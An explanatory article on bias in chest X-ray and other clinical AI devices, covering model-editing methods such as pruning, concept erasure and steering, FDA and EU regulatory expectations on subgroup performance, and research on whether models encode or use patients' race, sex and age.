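# Editing a model's internals to remove bias from clinical AI devices

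## What is bias in a clinical AI device, and what does it mean to edit a model?

A clinical AI device is software that uses a trained model for a medical purpose and legally counts as a medical device. A common kind takes a chest X-ray and returns a score for each of several diseases, and a hospital may use the scores to decide whose scan a radiologist opens first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety and effectiveness of such devices. In the European Union, notified bodies do much of the checking. These are independent organisations that national authorities designate to assess medical devices before makers may sell them. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

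A clinical AI device can perform well on average and still perform worse for some patients. Bias here means a difference in performance for or against a group of patients, the definition used in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which unjustified differences in care are a concern. One response is to collect better data and retrain the model. Another is model editing, which changes the trained model's weights or internal activations directly, without retraining it from scratch. Most editing experiments have used research models, and their results may not carry over to authorised devices.

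### A gap that the headline figure hides

A hypothetical chest X-ray classifier gives each image a score for disease and flags the patient as ill if the score is 0.5 or above. The table gives invented counts for two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 200 who are ill. The groups are alike except that the model scores each patient in group B exactly 0.2 lower than an otherwise identical patient in group A.

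| Score (invented data) | Group A, ill | Group A, healthy | Group B, ill | Group B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 140 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 640 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 640 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, which is 180 of 200 in group A and 140 of 200 in group B. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model labels healthy, which is 640 of 800 in group A and 720 of 800 in group B. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy, or one minus the sensitivity.

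| Measure (invented data) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 30% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.875 | 0.875 |

A performance gap is any difference between two groups in an error rate or accuracy measure. The most important one here is the underdiagnosis gap, the difference in how often the device reports ill patients as healthy. In the example, it is 20 percentage points.

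Makers and researchers often lead with the measure in the last row, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across both groups, the table contains 400 × 1,600 = 640,000 such pairs, and the ill patient ranks higher in the equivalent of 544,000, so the overall AUROC is 0.85. Raising every score in group B by 0.2 eliminates the underdiagnosis gap but moves the overall AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.875. Reporting AUROC separately for each group would not expose the problem either, since the two figures are identical. AUROC measures only ranking, so it misses harm that arises at the threshold, as it does in this example.

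The same effect appears in real X-rays. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept the scores of one trained research classifier and changed only its thresholds for rare findings. On 1,500 test images from a Vietnamese dataset, the miss rate for those findings in the worse-off sex group fell from 50.7% to 15.7%, while the ranking measures did not change. The test set held only 56 positive cases of rare findings, so these miss rates are rough. However, rare-finding alerts rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies.

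### Underdiagnosis in research models

The 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues is the usual starting point for this subject. They trained a standard image network on each of three large public collections of US chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images). A "no finding" label meant that none of the listed diseases was present, so an underdiagnosis was a "no finding" output for a patient who had at least one of them. This error is a false positive for the "no finding" label, which is why papers often report underdiagnosis as a false-positive rate. The researchers used the same threshold for all patients and never gave the model their race, sex, age or insurance.

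The average AUROC, between 0.805 and 0.859 depending on the collection, was at or near the best of its time. Yet in the collection from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for female, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance that often covers people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, as group B does in the invented table, which suggests errors in one direction rather than general noise. The pattern was different in the collection from the National Institutes of Health, a research hospital that selects its patients. Men and people over 80 fared worst there, though the figure for people over 80 came from a very small sample.

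Newer models have the same problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a research model that learned from X-rays paired with their written reports. CheXzero is a foundation model, a large general model on which a device maker can build a specific product. On 666 images, it matched or beat three board-certified radiologists at detecting several conditions, with an AUROC of 0.917 for one condition, but its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than theirs.

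Such papers calculate the gap between groups in different ways, so readers comparing them should check what each one subtracts. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) compares each group with the largest group. Others report the "equal opportunity difference", which is the difference in sensitivity, again 20 points in the invented example.

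### Where the gap comes from

The most familiar source of bias is unrepresentative data. *Machine learning for medical imaging* defines dataset bias as a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it should work on. In the Boston collection, about 68% of the images with a recorded race came from white patients and 6% from Hispanic patients, which left far fewer images of Hispanic patients to train on.

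Biased labels are harder to deal with. If doctors have missed disease more often in group B, the patients they missed are labeled healthy in the training data, and the model learns to repeat the error. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raised this problem with the 2021 study. Because its test images came from the same pool as its training images, a model that copied the doctors' misses would look accurate, and one that correctly spotted the missed disease would be marked wrong. They also noted that software had extracted the labels from radiology reports, and that disease was not equally common in the groups, so a single threshold should produce unequal error rates anyway. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where prevalence differs. The two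 positions are compatible, since a measured gap is a reason for concern even though it isn't enough to establish the cause. Biased labels seriously limit editing, because changing a model's internals does not correct the labels later used to test it.

A shortcut is a cue that goes along with disease in the training data without being part of the disease. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ultrasound clinics that receive patients at different stages of illness. A model trained on their images can learn to associate the diagnosis with the marks a particular scanner leaves, and it then fails where that association is absent. Some such cues are legitimate. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a model forced to ignore it would predict worse. Whether a model harms patients merely because it encodes their age, sex or race is a separate question.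 The paper mainly argues that different causes of bias can leave identical traces in the data but need different remedies, so no single method will work for all of them.

Finally, a threshold may suit one group and not another. This is the invented classifier's only problem, since it ranks patients equally well in both groups. A threshold of 0.3 for group B would close the gap without changing the model, but the hospital would then need to know each patient's group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also object that small groups give unreliable thresholds, that the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that self-reported race is not a stable category. These difficulties are part of the reason for looking inside the model instead.

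### What is inside the model

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to produce one number, called its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary from image to image.

A model's representation of an input, also called an embedding, is the list of activations it computes to stand for that input. RAD-DINO, a radiology foundation model, turns each X-ray into 768 numbers. A small final component, the head, converts this list into disease scores. Askari and Golnari left three foundation models unchanged and trained only the heads.

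A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's representations to test what information those representations contain. Yang and colleagues trained one on the second-to-last layer of CheXzero, using 480 X-rays. It identified female patients with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. A model's demographic encoding is the degree to which a probe can predict a protected attribute from its representations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the disease score depends on it.

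Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, task-specific dataset, which shifts its weights. Editing aims to change the model in a more targeted way. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can be expensive for large models and that the resulting changes have no readable meaning.

### Pruning, erasure and steering

Suppose the whole gap in the invented classifier comes from one neuron just before the head. The neuron outputs 1 for patients in group B and 0 for patients in group A, and the head gives that output a weight of −0.2.

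Neuron pruning switches off chosen units or weights of the trained network once, before the model is used on any new patient. Here, setting the neuron to zero returns the missing 0.2 to group B and closes the gap. In practice, someone has to find the right units. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) does this by calculating how strongly a measure of bias responds to each neuron, removing the most influential ones, then measuring again and repeating.

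Concept erasure changes representations so that a stated class of predictors can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The edit comes after the layers that produce the representation and before whatever uses it next. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor, which can only compute weighted sums, can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. They also derived the smallest edit that achieves this. In the example, that edit sets the neuron to 0.5 for everyone, which lowers group A's scores by 0.1 and raises group B's by 0.1, so the two groups' scores match.

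Steering adds, subtracts or clamps a direction in the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) obtains the direction by running the model on an input and on a counterfactual version with the sensitive attribute changed, then taking the difference in activations. The framework's developers choose the steering strength by trial because more fairness tends to reduce accuracy. Clamping the invented neuron at zero closes the gap between the two groups' scores, but adding the same amount for every patient shifts both groups equally and leaves their scores 0.2 apart.

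Real networks are rarely this tidy, and naming a direction after a concept is little evidence that it represents that concept. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some vectors meant to represent pneumonia performed within or near the range of 20 random vectors.

### Why a maker might prefer to edit

The appeal of editing a model is mostly practical. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little computation to apply, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Pruning can also be quick. On hospital records, Marcinkevičs and colleagues needed only a few pruning steps, while the original training took up to 1,000 passes through the data. They envisioned one hospital training a classifier and several others adopting it, each adjusting it on local data to suit its own patients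 and fairness concerns.

Editing also suits a company that builds on somebody else's foundation model. The company may lack the original training data and the computing power to repeat the training, but it can prune the model if it has access to the weights, or erase information from the representations if it has access to those. An edited model also doesn't necessarily need to know a patient's group when it is used. *FairPrune* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) pruned skin-disease classifiers without further fine-tuning, and the finished models took only the image as input.

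Even an edit that needs little data needs some in which the protected attribute is recorded. Marcinkevičs and colleagues used about 1,000 images to try to reduce a gap between white and Hispanic patients in pneumonia detection. Pruning cut the average difference in sensitivity from 14 points to 9 in one network and to 11 in another. They suggested that overfitting to the small sample was one possible reason for the limited improvement, and advised that when data are scarce and the initial bias is large, it may be wiser to retrain from scratch or correct the model's outputs.

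## What do US and EU rules require device makers to show about bias?

US and EU device law both require a maker to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Those risks include missed or false diagnoses in one group of patients, so a performance gap between groups matters, but neither law sets a maximum gap. More specific expectations about bias appear in documents with very different legal force. The main US documents are FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. The main EU documents are the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the AI Act, and a proposal to reform the MDR.

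| Text | Legal force | Position for devices in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US device statute and FDA regulations | Binding | In force |
| FDA draft lifecycle guidance | Recommendation only | Draft; FDA plans a final version in fiscal 2027 |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | None | Comment period closed on 19 October |
| MDR, Annex I | Binding | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Binding | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
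| AI Act, Article 4a | A permission, not a duty | Added by the 2026 amendments |
| MDR reform, COM(2025) 1023 | None yet | Commission proposal |

### The US legal test

What a maker must show depends on the route to market. The FDA requires premarket approval for the highest-risk devices, and the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, assuming adequate directions and warnings. It is effective when it will give clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population". A device could meet that definition while working badly for a minority of patients. The harm to them would then have to count under safety, as a risk weighed against the benefits.

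Most AI devices take a different route, called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market (the "predicate"). The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate does not have to use AI. Because the test compares the new device with the predicate, it gives makers little reason to narrow an existing gap in performance between patient groups. If the predicate misses more disease in one group, a new device with the same gap might still qualify.

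A device with no predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low to moderate. The FDA then classifies the new device type and can attach "special controls", which are binding requirements for that type and can include specific tests.

### Performance in subgroups

The draft lifecycle guidance is the most detailed US document on bias. It is not binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. Makers still have a practical reason to follow its recommendations, which draw on the FDA's experience of reviewing AI devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. No final version seems to have appeared since.

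The FDA defines AI bias as a potential tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way. The errors may affect all intended patients or only a subset, such as patients of one sex or age group, in one care setting, or imaged with one type of scanner, so the definition covers more than gaps between demographic groups. The agency also recommends evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, which is close to how researchers use the term "bias".

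Makers should plan their subgroup analysis before the study begins. The FDA suggests breaking results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, equipment and, where it matters, the user's skill. The device's labelling should give performance for important subgroups, with confidence intervals, at each operating point (threshold setting). These results would show a gap like the one in the invented chest X-ray classifier, which was not visible in its AUROC.

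The recommendation is weaker on sample size. Unless the maker claims a specific level of performance for a subgroup, the study needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients from that subgroup, which need not be enough for a statistically conclusive result. For the invented classifier, with 200 ill patients in each group, the 20-point underdiagnosis gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 28 points. If the study had included only 20 ill patients from group B and the device had missed six of them, the gap would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from just below zero to about 41, and a reviewer could not tell whether there was a serious gap or none.

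Because of this distinction, a maker that edits a model to close a gap for Black patients could report much less evidence if it doesn't advertise the edit. Advertising that the edit closed the gap is arguably a subgroup claim, so the maker needs a study large enough to support it.

Demographic information may be missing altogether, particularly in archived data. In that case, the FDA recommends that the maker explain why it is missing, why the evidence is sufficient without it, and how the maker has controlled the resulting risk. If the data show that the device performs poorly in a subgroup, it may be unsafe for those patients, and the FDA may authorise it for a narrower population. This protects the excluded patients from bad results but leaves them without the device.

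The appropriate study also depends on who acts on the output. For imaging devices that help a clinician decide, the FDA usually relies on reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. Testing the model alone would not show whether an edit that equalises its scores also equalises the final diagnoses, because radiologists may respond differently to the same score in different patients.

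### Data, labels and the test set

Most of the draft's advice on controlling bias concerns data. The FDA recommends representative data for development, testing and monitoring, and warns that models can learn shortcuts, such as relying on a ruler that appears in photographs of melanoma. The agency also describes a model that wrongly relies on demographic information, or on something correlated with it, because one group had more disease in the training data. Concept erasure targets this kind of reliance, although the FDA does not mention the technique.

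A shortcut is especially hard to detect if it also appears in the test data, because the model then appears accurate. The FDA therefore advises makers to test on data from sites not used in development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers that use foreign data should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

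The draft also covers biased labels, a problem Bernhardt and colleagues raised about research on underdiagnosis. A device's results are only as reliable as the reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. The FDA recommends that makers describe how they established that standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the answers, the maker should report their qualifications, what they saw and how much they disagreed. These details would help a reviewer judge the labels but would not reveal an error that all the clinicians shared.

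Excluded images can also distort the results. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of two skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app may appear more accurate only because it has discarded difficult cases. The agency recommends a worst-case analysis that assumes the model would have failed on every rejected image. The same analysis would be useful when measuring demographic gaps, since a filter that rejects more images from one group could make a gap look smaller while leaving more of those patients without a result.

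The FDA advises against adjusting a model in response to its test results, and recommends keeping the test data away from the developers. This is particularly important for model editing because an edit normally starts from a measured gap. If the maker measured that gap on the final test set and then chose which neurons to prune, it would need new patients to test the result independently. The maker should also explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it released.

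The technical description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model. It should cover the model's architecture, parameters and thresholds, and any processing of its outputs. For a pruned model, that would presumably include which units the maker removed and how it chose them. If the maker started from a pre-trained model, the FDA recommends naming the dataset used to train it and explaining how the maker obtained it. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may find this difficult.

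### Monitoring after release

Premarket testing cannot control every risk, because patients, equipment and patterns of disease change. The FDA suggests that device makers have a plan to monitor changes in performance and their likely causes, such as shifts in patient demographics, disease prevalence or input data. Its suggested components for the plan do not specifically include error rates by demographic group.

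The route to market determines whether a maker must submit such a plan. The FDA generally does not require one for a 510(k) device unless a special control for that device type does. The agency may create such a control for a De Novo device, and it may make monitoring a condition of premarket approval. Makers on every route must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports are a poor way to find a performance gap, because a single missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary error and the pattern appears only when someone counts errors by group.

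Monitoring may lead makers to change the model further. Some changes need no new submission, and makers can seek advance authorisation for others through a predetermined change control plan.

### Generative devices

Generative devices produce open-ended outputs, such as a draft radiology report or an answer to a patient's question. The FDA says its discussion paper on these devices is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency expects in future submissions. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

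Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA paper in detail. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, has a commercial interest in lighter premarket requirements. The FDA paper outlines a system in which the evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Makers would first run benchmarks, which are reusable non-clinical tests, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, by methods ranging from tests on past patients' data to prospective clinical studies.

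Subgroup performance is one of ten proposed elements of benchmarking. According to Innolitics, it would cover dialects, accents and literacy levels as well as demographic groups. These additions make sense because a device that converses with patients might perform equally well for men and women but misunderstand people with a particular accent. The tests would cover "the final user-facing device", configured as patients or clinicians will use it, and not the foundation model alone. An edit that reduces bias in a foundation model would therefore still need testing in each finished device.

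The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and look for drift. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no premarket study could predict. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary for the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) says the agency has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority.

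A premarket study may never include enough patients from a small group to measure a performance gap, whereas monitoring after a device is on the market could accumulate them over time. But monitoring would reveal the gap only after the device had been used on those patients, and only if the hospitals recorded which group they belonged to.

Lenz also points out that the paper does not discuss how makers should set the design requirements on which their acceptance criteria are based. This omission is significant for bias because a requirement to benchmark subgroup performance has little force until somebody decides how large a gap counts as a failure.

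The paper also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a foundation model could give the FDA information about the model's training data and subgroup results. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. They would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

### The MDR's safety requirements

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021, and its Annex I lists the general safety and performance requirements for every device. A device must be safe and effective and perform as intended, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Software must also work reliably and repeatably for its intended use. The maker uses a clinical evaluation to help show that the device meets these requirements, and a notified body checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk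 software.

Annex I does not mention demographic bias, but its risk management duties are broad enough to cover it. A maker must identify known and foreseeable hazards, estimate and control the risks, and update this work with what it learns once the device is on the market. Researchers have reported underdiagnosis gaps in chest X-ray models since at least 2021, so the maker of such a device would find it hard to argue that the hazard was unforeseeable.

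It is less clear how to weigh benefits against risks when a device helps one group more than another. On one reading, a large benefit to most patients can outweigh a higher rate of missed disease in a minority. On another, "the patient" in Annex I includes each kind of patient the maker intends the device for, so its benefits must outweigh its risks within the minority too. The second reading fits the purpose of the requirement better, since a woman whose disease the device misses gains nothing from its accuracy in men. Even on that reading, a device could pass with a substantial gap between groups, as long as it did more good than harm in each.

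Annex I also ranks the ways of controlling a risk. Makers must apply them in this order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, take protective measures, including alarms, against risks that they cannot eliminate.
3. Provide safety information, such as warnings and contraindications, and train users where appropriate.

Reducing a risk "as far as possible" means reducing it as much as the maker can without worsening the overall balance of benefit and risk. For the invented classifier, correcting the low scores in group B would be a design measure, and sending group B's apparently healthy scans to a second radiologist would be a protective measure. A notice telling hospitals that the device misses more disease in group B would be safety information. The maker could not rely on the notice alone if a workable design change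 would reduce the risk.

US law does not impose the same ranking. The FDA told device makers to reduce unacceptable risks "by the appropriate means" in the preamble to a 1996 manufacturing rule, which it still cites. But the agency warns in the draft guidance that disclosing a significant risk to a subpopulation may not be enough to control it. Under both systems, a warning alone would probably not be an acceptable remedy for a clear case of bias.

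### The AI Act's duties on bias

The AI Act adds duties that deal with bias directly. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under the MDR's classification rules, most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment.

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. Its order of controls closely follows Annex I, starting with design and development, then mitigation and control, then information and training. Article 9 adds two requirements to those in Annex I. The maker must consider risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as risks to health and safety. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. A maker could hardly test for a known bias risk this way without choosing some measure of the gap, but the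 Act leaves the measure and the limit to the maker.

Article 10 requires makers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the maker intends the system to be used. They must also reflect the intended geographical and clinical setting, which matters when a device is developed in the US and sold in the EU.

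Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintained consistently throughout the product's life. It does not require equal accuracy between groups. Makers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs. For example, a device might label ill patients healthy and later learn from those labels. Article 13 requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups where appropriate.

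The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A device already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a later edit might bring an older device under the duties. Until 2028, the MDR remains the main legal basis on which a notified body can question a maker about bias.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

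A maker cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing the ethnicity of at least some patients. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data and prohibits its use, with some exceptions. Health data, including patients' scans, is also a special category, but sex and age are not.

Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments added to the AI Act, permits makers to use special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission and its strict conditions were previously in Article 10(5). A maker may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

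The permission helps model editing, which usually depends on such data. The word "correct" is broad enough to cover changes to the model as well as the dataset. However, the deletion rule could make it harder to check whether the bias has returned after the model is retrained, because the maker may no longer have the records with which it first measured the gap. It would have to justify keeping them for longer or collect new ones.

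### The proposed MDR reform

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider reform of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the Act would no longer apply directly to them. Instead, the Commission would take the AI Act's requirements into account when making more detailed rules under the MDR.

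The main argument for the change is that it would spare makers two overlapping sets of requirements. They already run a risk management system under the MDR, and Article 9 largely repeats that duty. The argument is weaker for Article 10, because nothing in Annex I of the MDR specifically requires a maker to examine its training data for bias. Unless the Commission wrote an equivalent rule, the change would remove the most explicit duty on bias that EU law is due to apply to devices. It might also leave makers unsure whether they could still rely on Article 4a.

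The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they can amend it first. Makers therefore have to plan for duties in 2028 that may never apply in their present form.

### Where an edit fits

Neuron pruning, concept erasure and steering do not appear in the FDA's draft guidance, Annex I of the MDR, or Articles 4a, 9, 10 and 15 of the AI Act. Neither Innolitics nor Lenz mentions them in describing the FDA's discussion paper. The rules do not favor one way of changing a model over another, so a maker may edit a model's internals if it can show that the result is safe and effective.

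The rules do, however, focus heavily on data. The duties in Article 10 apply to the data, and editing a model does not change its training data. A maker that found one ethnic group badly underrepresented in its training data could list pruning among its measures to mitigate the bias, but it would still need to show that its datasets were sufficiently representative. Editing fits more easily under Article 9, as a way of controlling risk, and under Annex I of the MDR.

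Most edits look like design measures in the MDR's order of controls. Pruning a network or adding a fixed erasure step before release changes how the device works for every patient and requires nothing of users. Steering is harder to classify because the trained weights still produce the biased activations, and an added component counteracts them each time the model runs. Steering could count as a protective measure, since the hazard would return if the component failed, or as a design measure, since the component is part of the released software, like the weights. The MDR does not settle this, but a maker that relies on steering should at least be ready to show what happens if the added component fails.

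An edit that counts as design may still not be enough, because the maker must reduce the risk as far as possible. A notified body could reasonably ask whether better data, retraining or a different threshold would have reduced it further. In the pneumonia experiment by Marcinkevičs and colleagues, the better of the two pruned networks still had a 9-point gap in sensitivity. If that network were part of a device, its maker would have to justify the gap, consider further design changes and protective measures, and tell users about any remaining risk.

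The maker would also have to account for any harm the edit caused. In the invented classifier, raising group B's scores by 0.2 finds 40 more of its 200 ill patients, but it also flags 80 more of its 800 healthy ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only means that a radiologist opens the scan sooner, the 40 extra diagnoses probably outweigh the 80 false alarms. If flagged patients go straight to an invasive test, the maker would need much stronger evidence that the edit had made the device safer.

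## Does a model harm patients because it encodes their race, sex or age?

Most proposals to edit a medical AI model rest on the premise that the model makes unequal errors because it encodes a protected attribute. That premise contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Encoding: the model's representations contain the attribute. A probe that predicts it better than chance in new patients is enough to show this.
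- Use: the disease score depends on that information. Researchers have to remove or change the information and show that predictions change by more than they do after a similar edit unrelated to the attribute.
- Harm: the dependence makes errors worse for some group. Showing this takes error rates for each group at the device's working threshold, with and without the dependence, and labels that are accurate for every group.

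All three claims hold in the invented chest X-ray classifier, where one neuron marks the patients in group B and the head subtracts 0.2 from their scores. If the head gave that neuron a weight of zero, a probe could still identify each patient's group, but the scores would not depend on the neuron, so pruning it would not change them. If disease were rarer in group B, lowering that group's scores somewhat might make them more accurate. The evidence on all three claims comes from research models, not authorised devices.

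### What models encode

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55 and the patients' diagnoses no more than 0.61, so neither explained the result. The networks did better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels, and they also worked on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers concluded that making a model "colorblind" by removing racial information might be impossible in medical imaging.

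The study showed that a network can detect race from scans, but not that disease models use it. Gichoya and colleagues reported no new disparities in performance, but suggested from earlier reports of performance gaps that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes. Their own experiments did not test this. Race is also harder to predict from some kinds of scan than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound were less accurate than those of age and sex, transferred poorly between institutions, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

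Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) later studied two foundation models in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*. They trained probes to predict age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type from the models' embeddings. They then deleted up to half of the numbers in each embedding, starting with those that contributed most to the demographic prediction, and retrained the probes. The AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the other predictions barely changed. The information is spread redundantly across the embedding, so pruning a few units is unlikely to make an attribute unreadable. Disease prediction also stayed stable, but this is weak evidence about whether disease classifiers use demographic information, because that information was still available to them.

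A probe may also predict one attribute from signs of another. An X-ray doesn't show a patient's insurance type, for example, but a probe could predict it partly from signs of age. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) analysed X-rays in which people aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the images from patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and 28% of those from patients with Medicaid.

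### Whether disease models use it

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why a probe cannot show whether a model uses the patient characteristics it encodes. They took a network trained to detect disease in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, froze its weights, and trained a new final layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The same test on a network trained only on everyday photographs also gave 0.78, and a network with random weights gave 0.67. The photograph network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, so the same result from the disease network is no evidence that it uses race to diagnose.

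They also plotted the main directions in which the disease model's representations varied. Younger patients clustered with "no finding", but race and sex showed no obvious pattern. Visual inspection can miss weak effects, and some of the team's statistical tests did find associations between race and the disease outputs.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much disease classifiers use patient attributes, on 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. For each of 24 attributes, the researchers estimated the part of a representation that a linear model could predict from the attribute and subtracted it. They then retrained a linear disease classifier on what was left and recorded the fall in AUROC, averaged over ten findings and six foundation models.

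| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing age lowered performance by 0.012. The size of the loss depended mostly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding in the patients' records, and much less on how easily a probe could detect it. Kim and colleagues also found an AUROC gap of 0.071 between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups. Removing race barely changed this gap (0.070), and removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079.

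These results weaken the case for removing race or sex from such models, but they do not rule out harm. The study counted an attribute as used only if removing it lowered the AUROC. In the invented classifier, removing the group signal raises the overall AUROC, so this test would miss the dependence that causes the entire underdiagnosis gap. The study also removed the attributes only linearly. A small neural network could still predict sex afterwards with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a device with a more complex head might still use them.

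Part of the racial gap is probably due to chance. The gap is the highest group's AUROC minus the lowest's, and it will be above zero even when a model works equally well for every group, because each AUROC is estimated from a limited number of patients. Using X-rays from the same hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median racial gap of 0.060, when chance alone would produce about 0.046. Editing the model can't be expected to remove the part due to chance.

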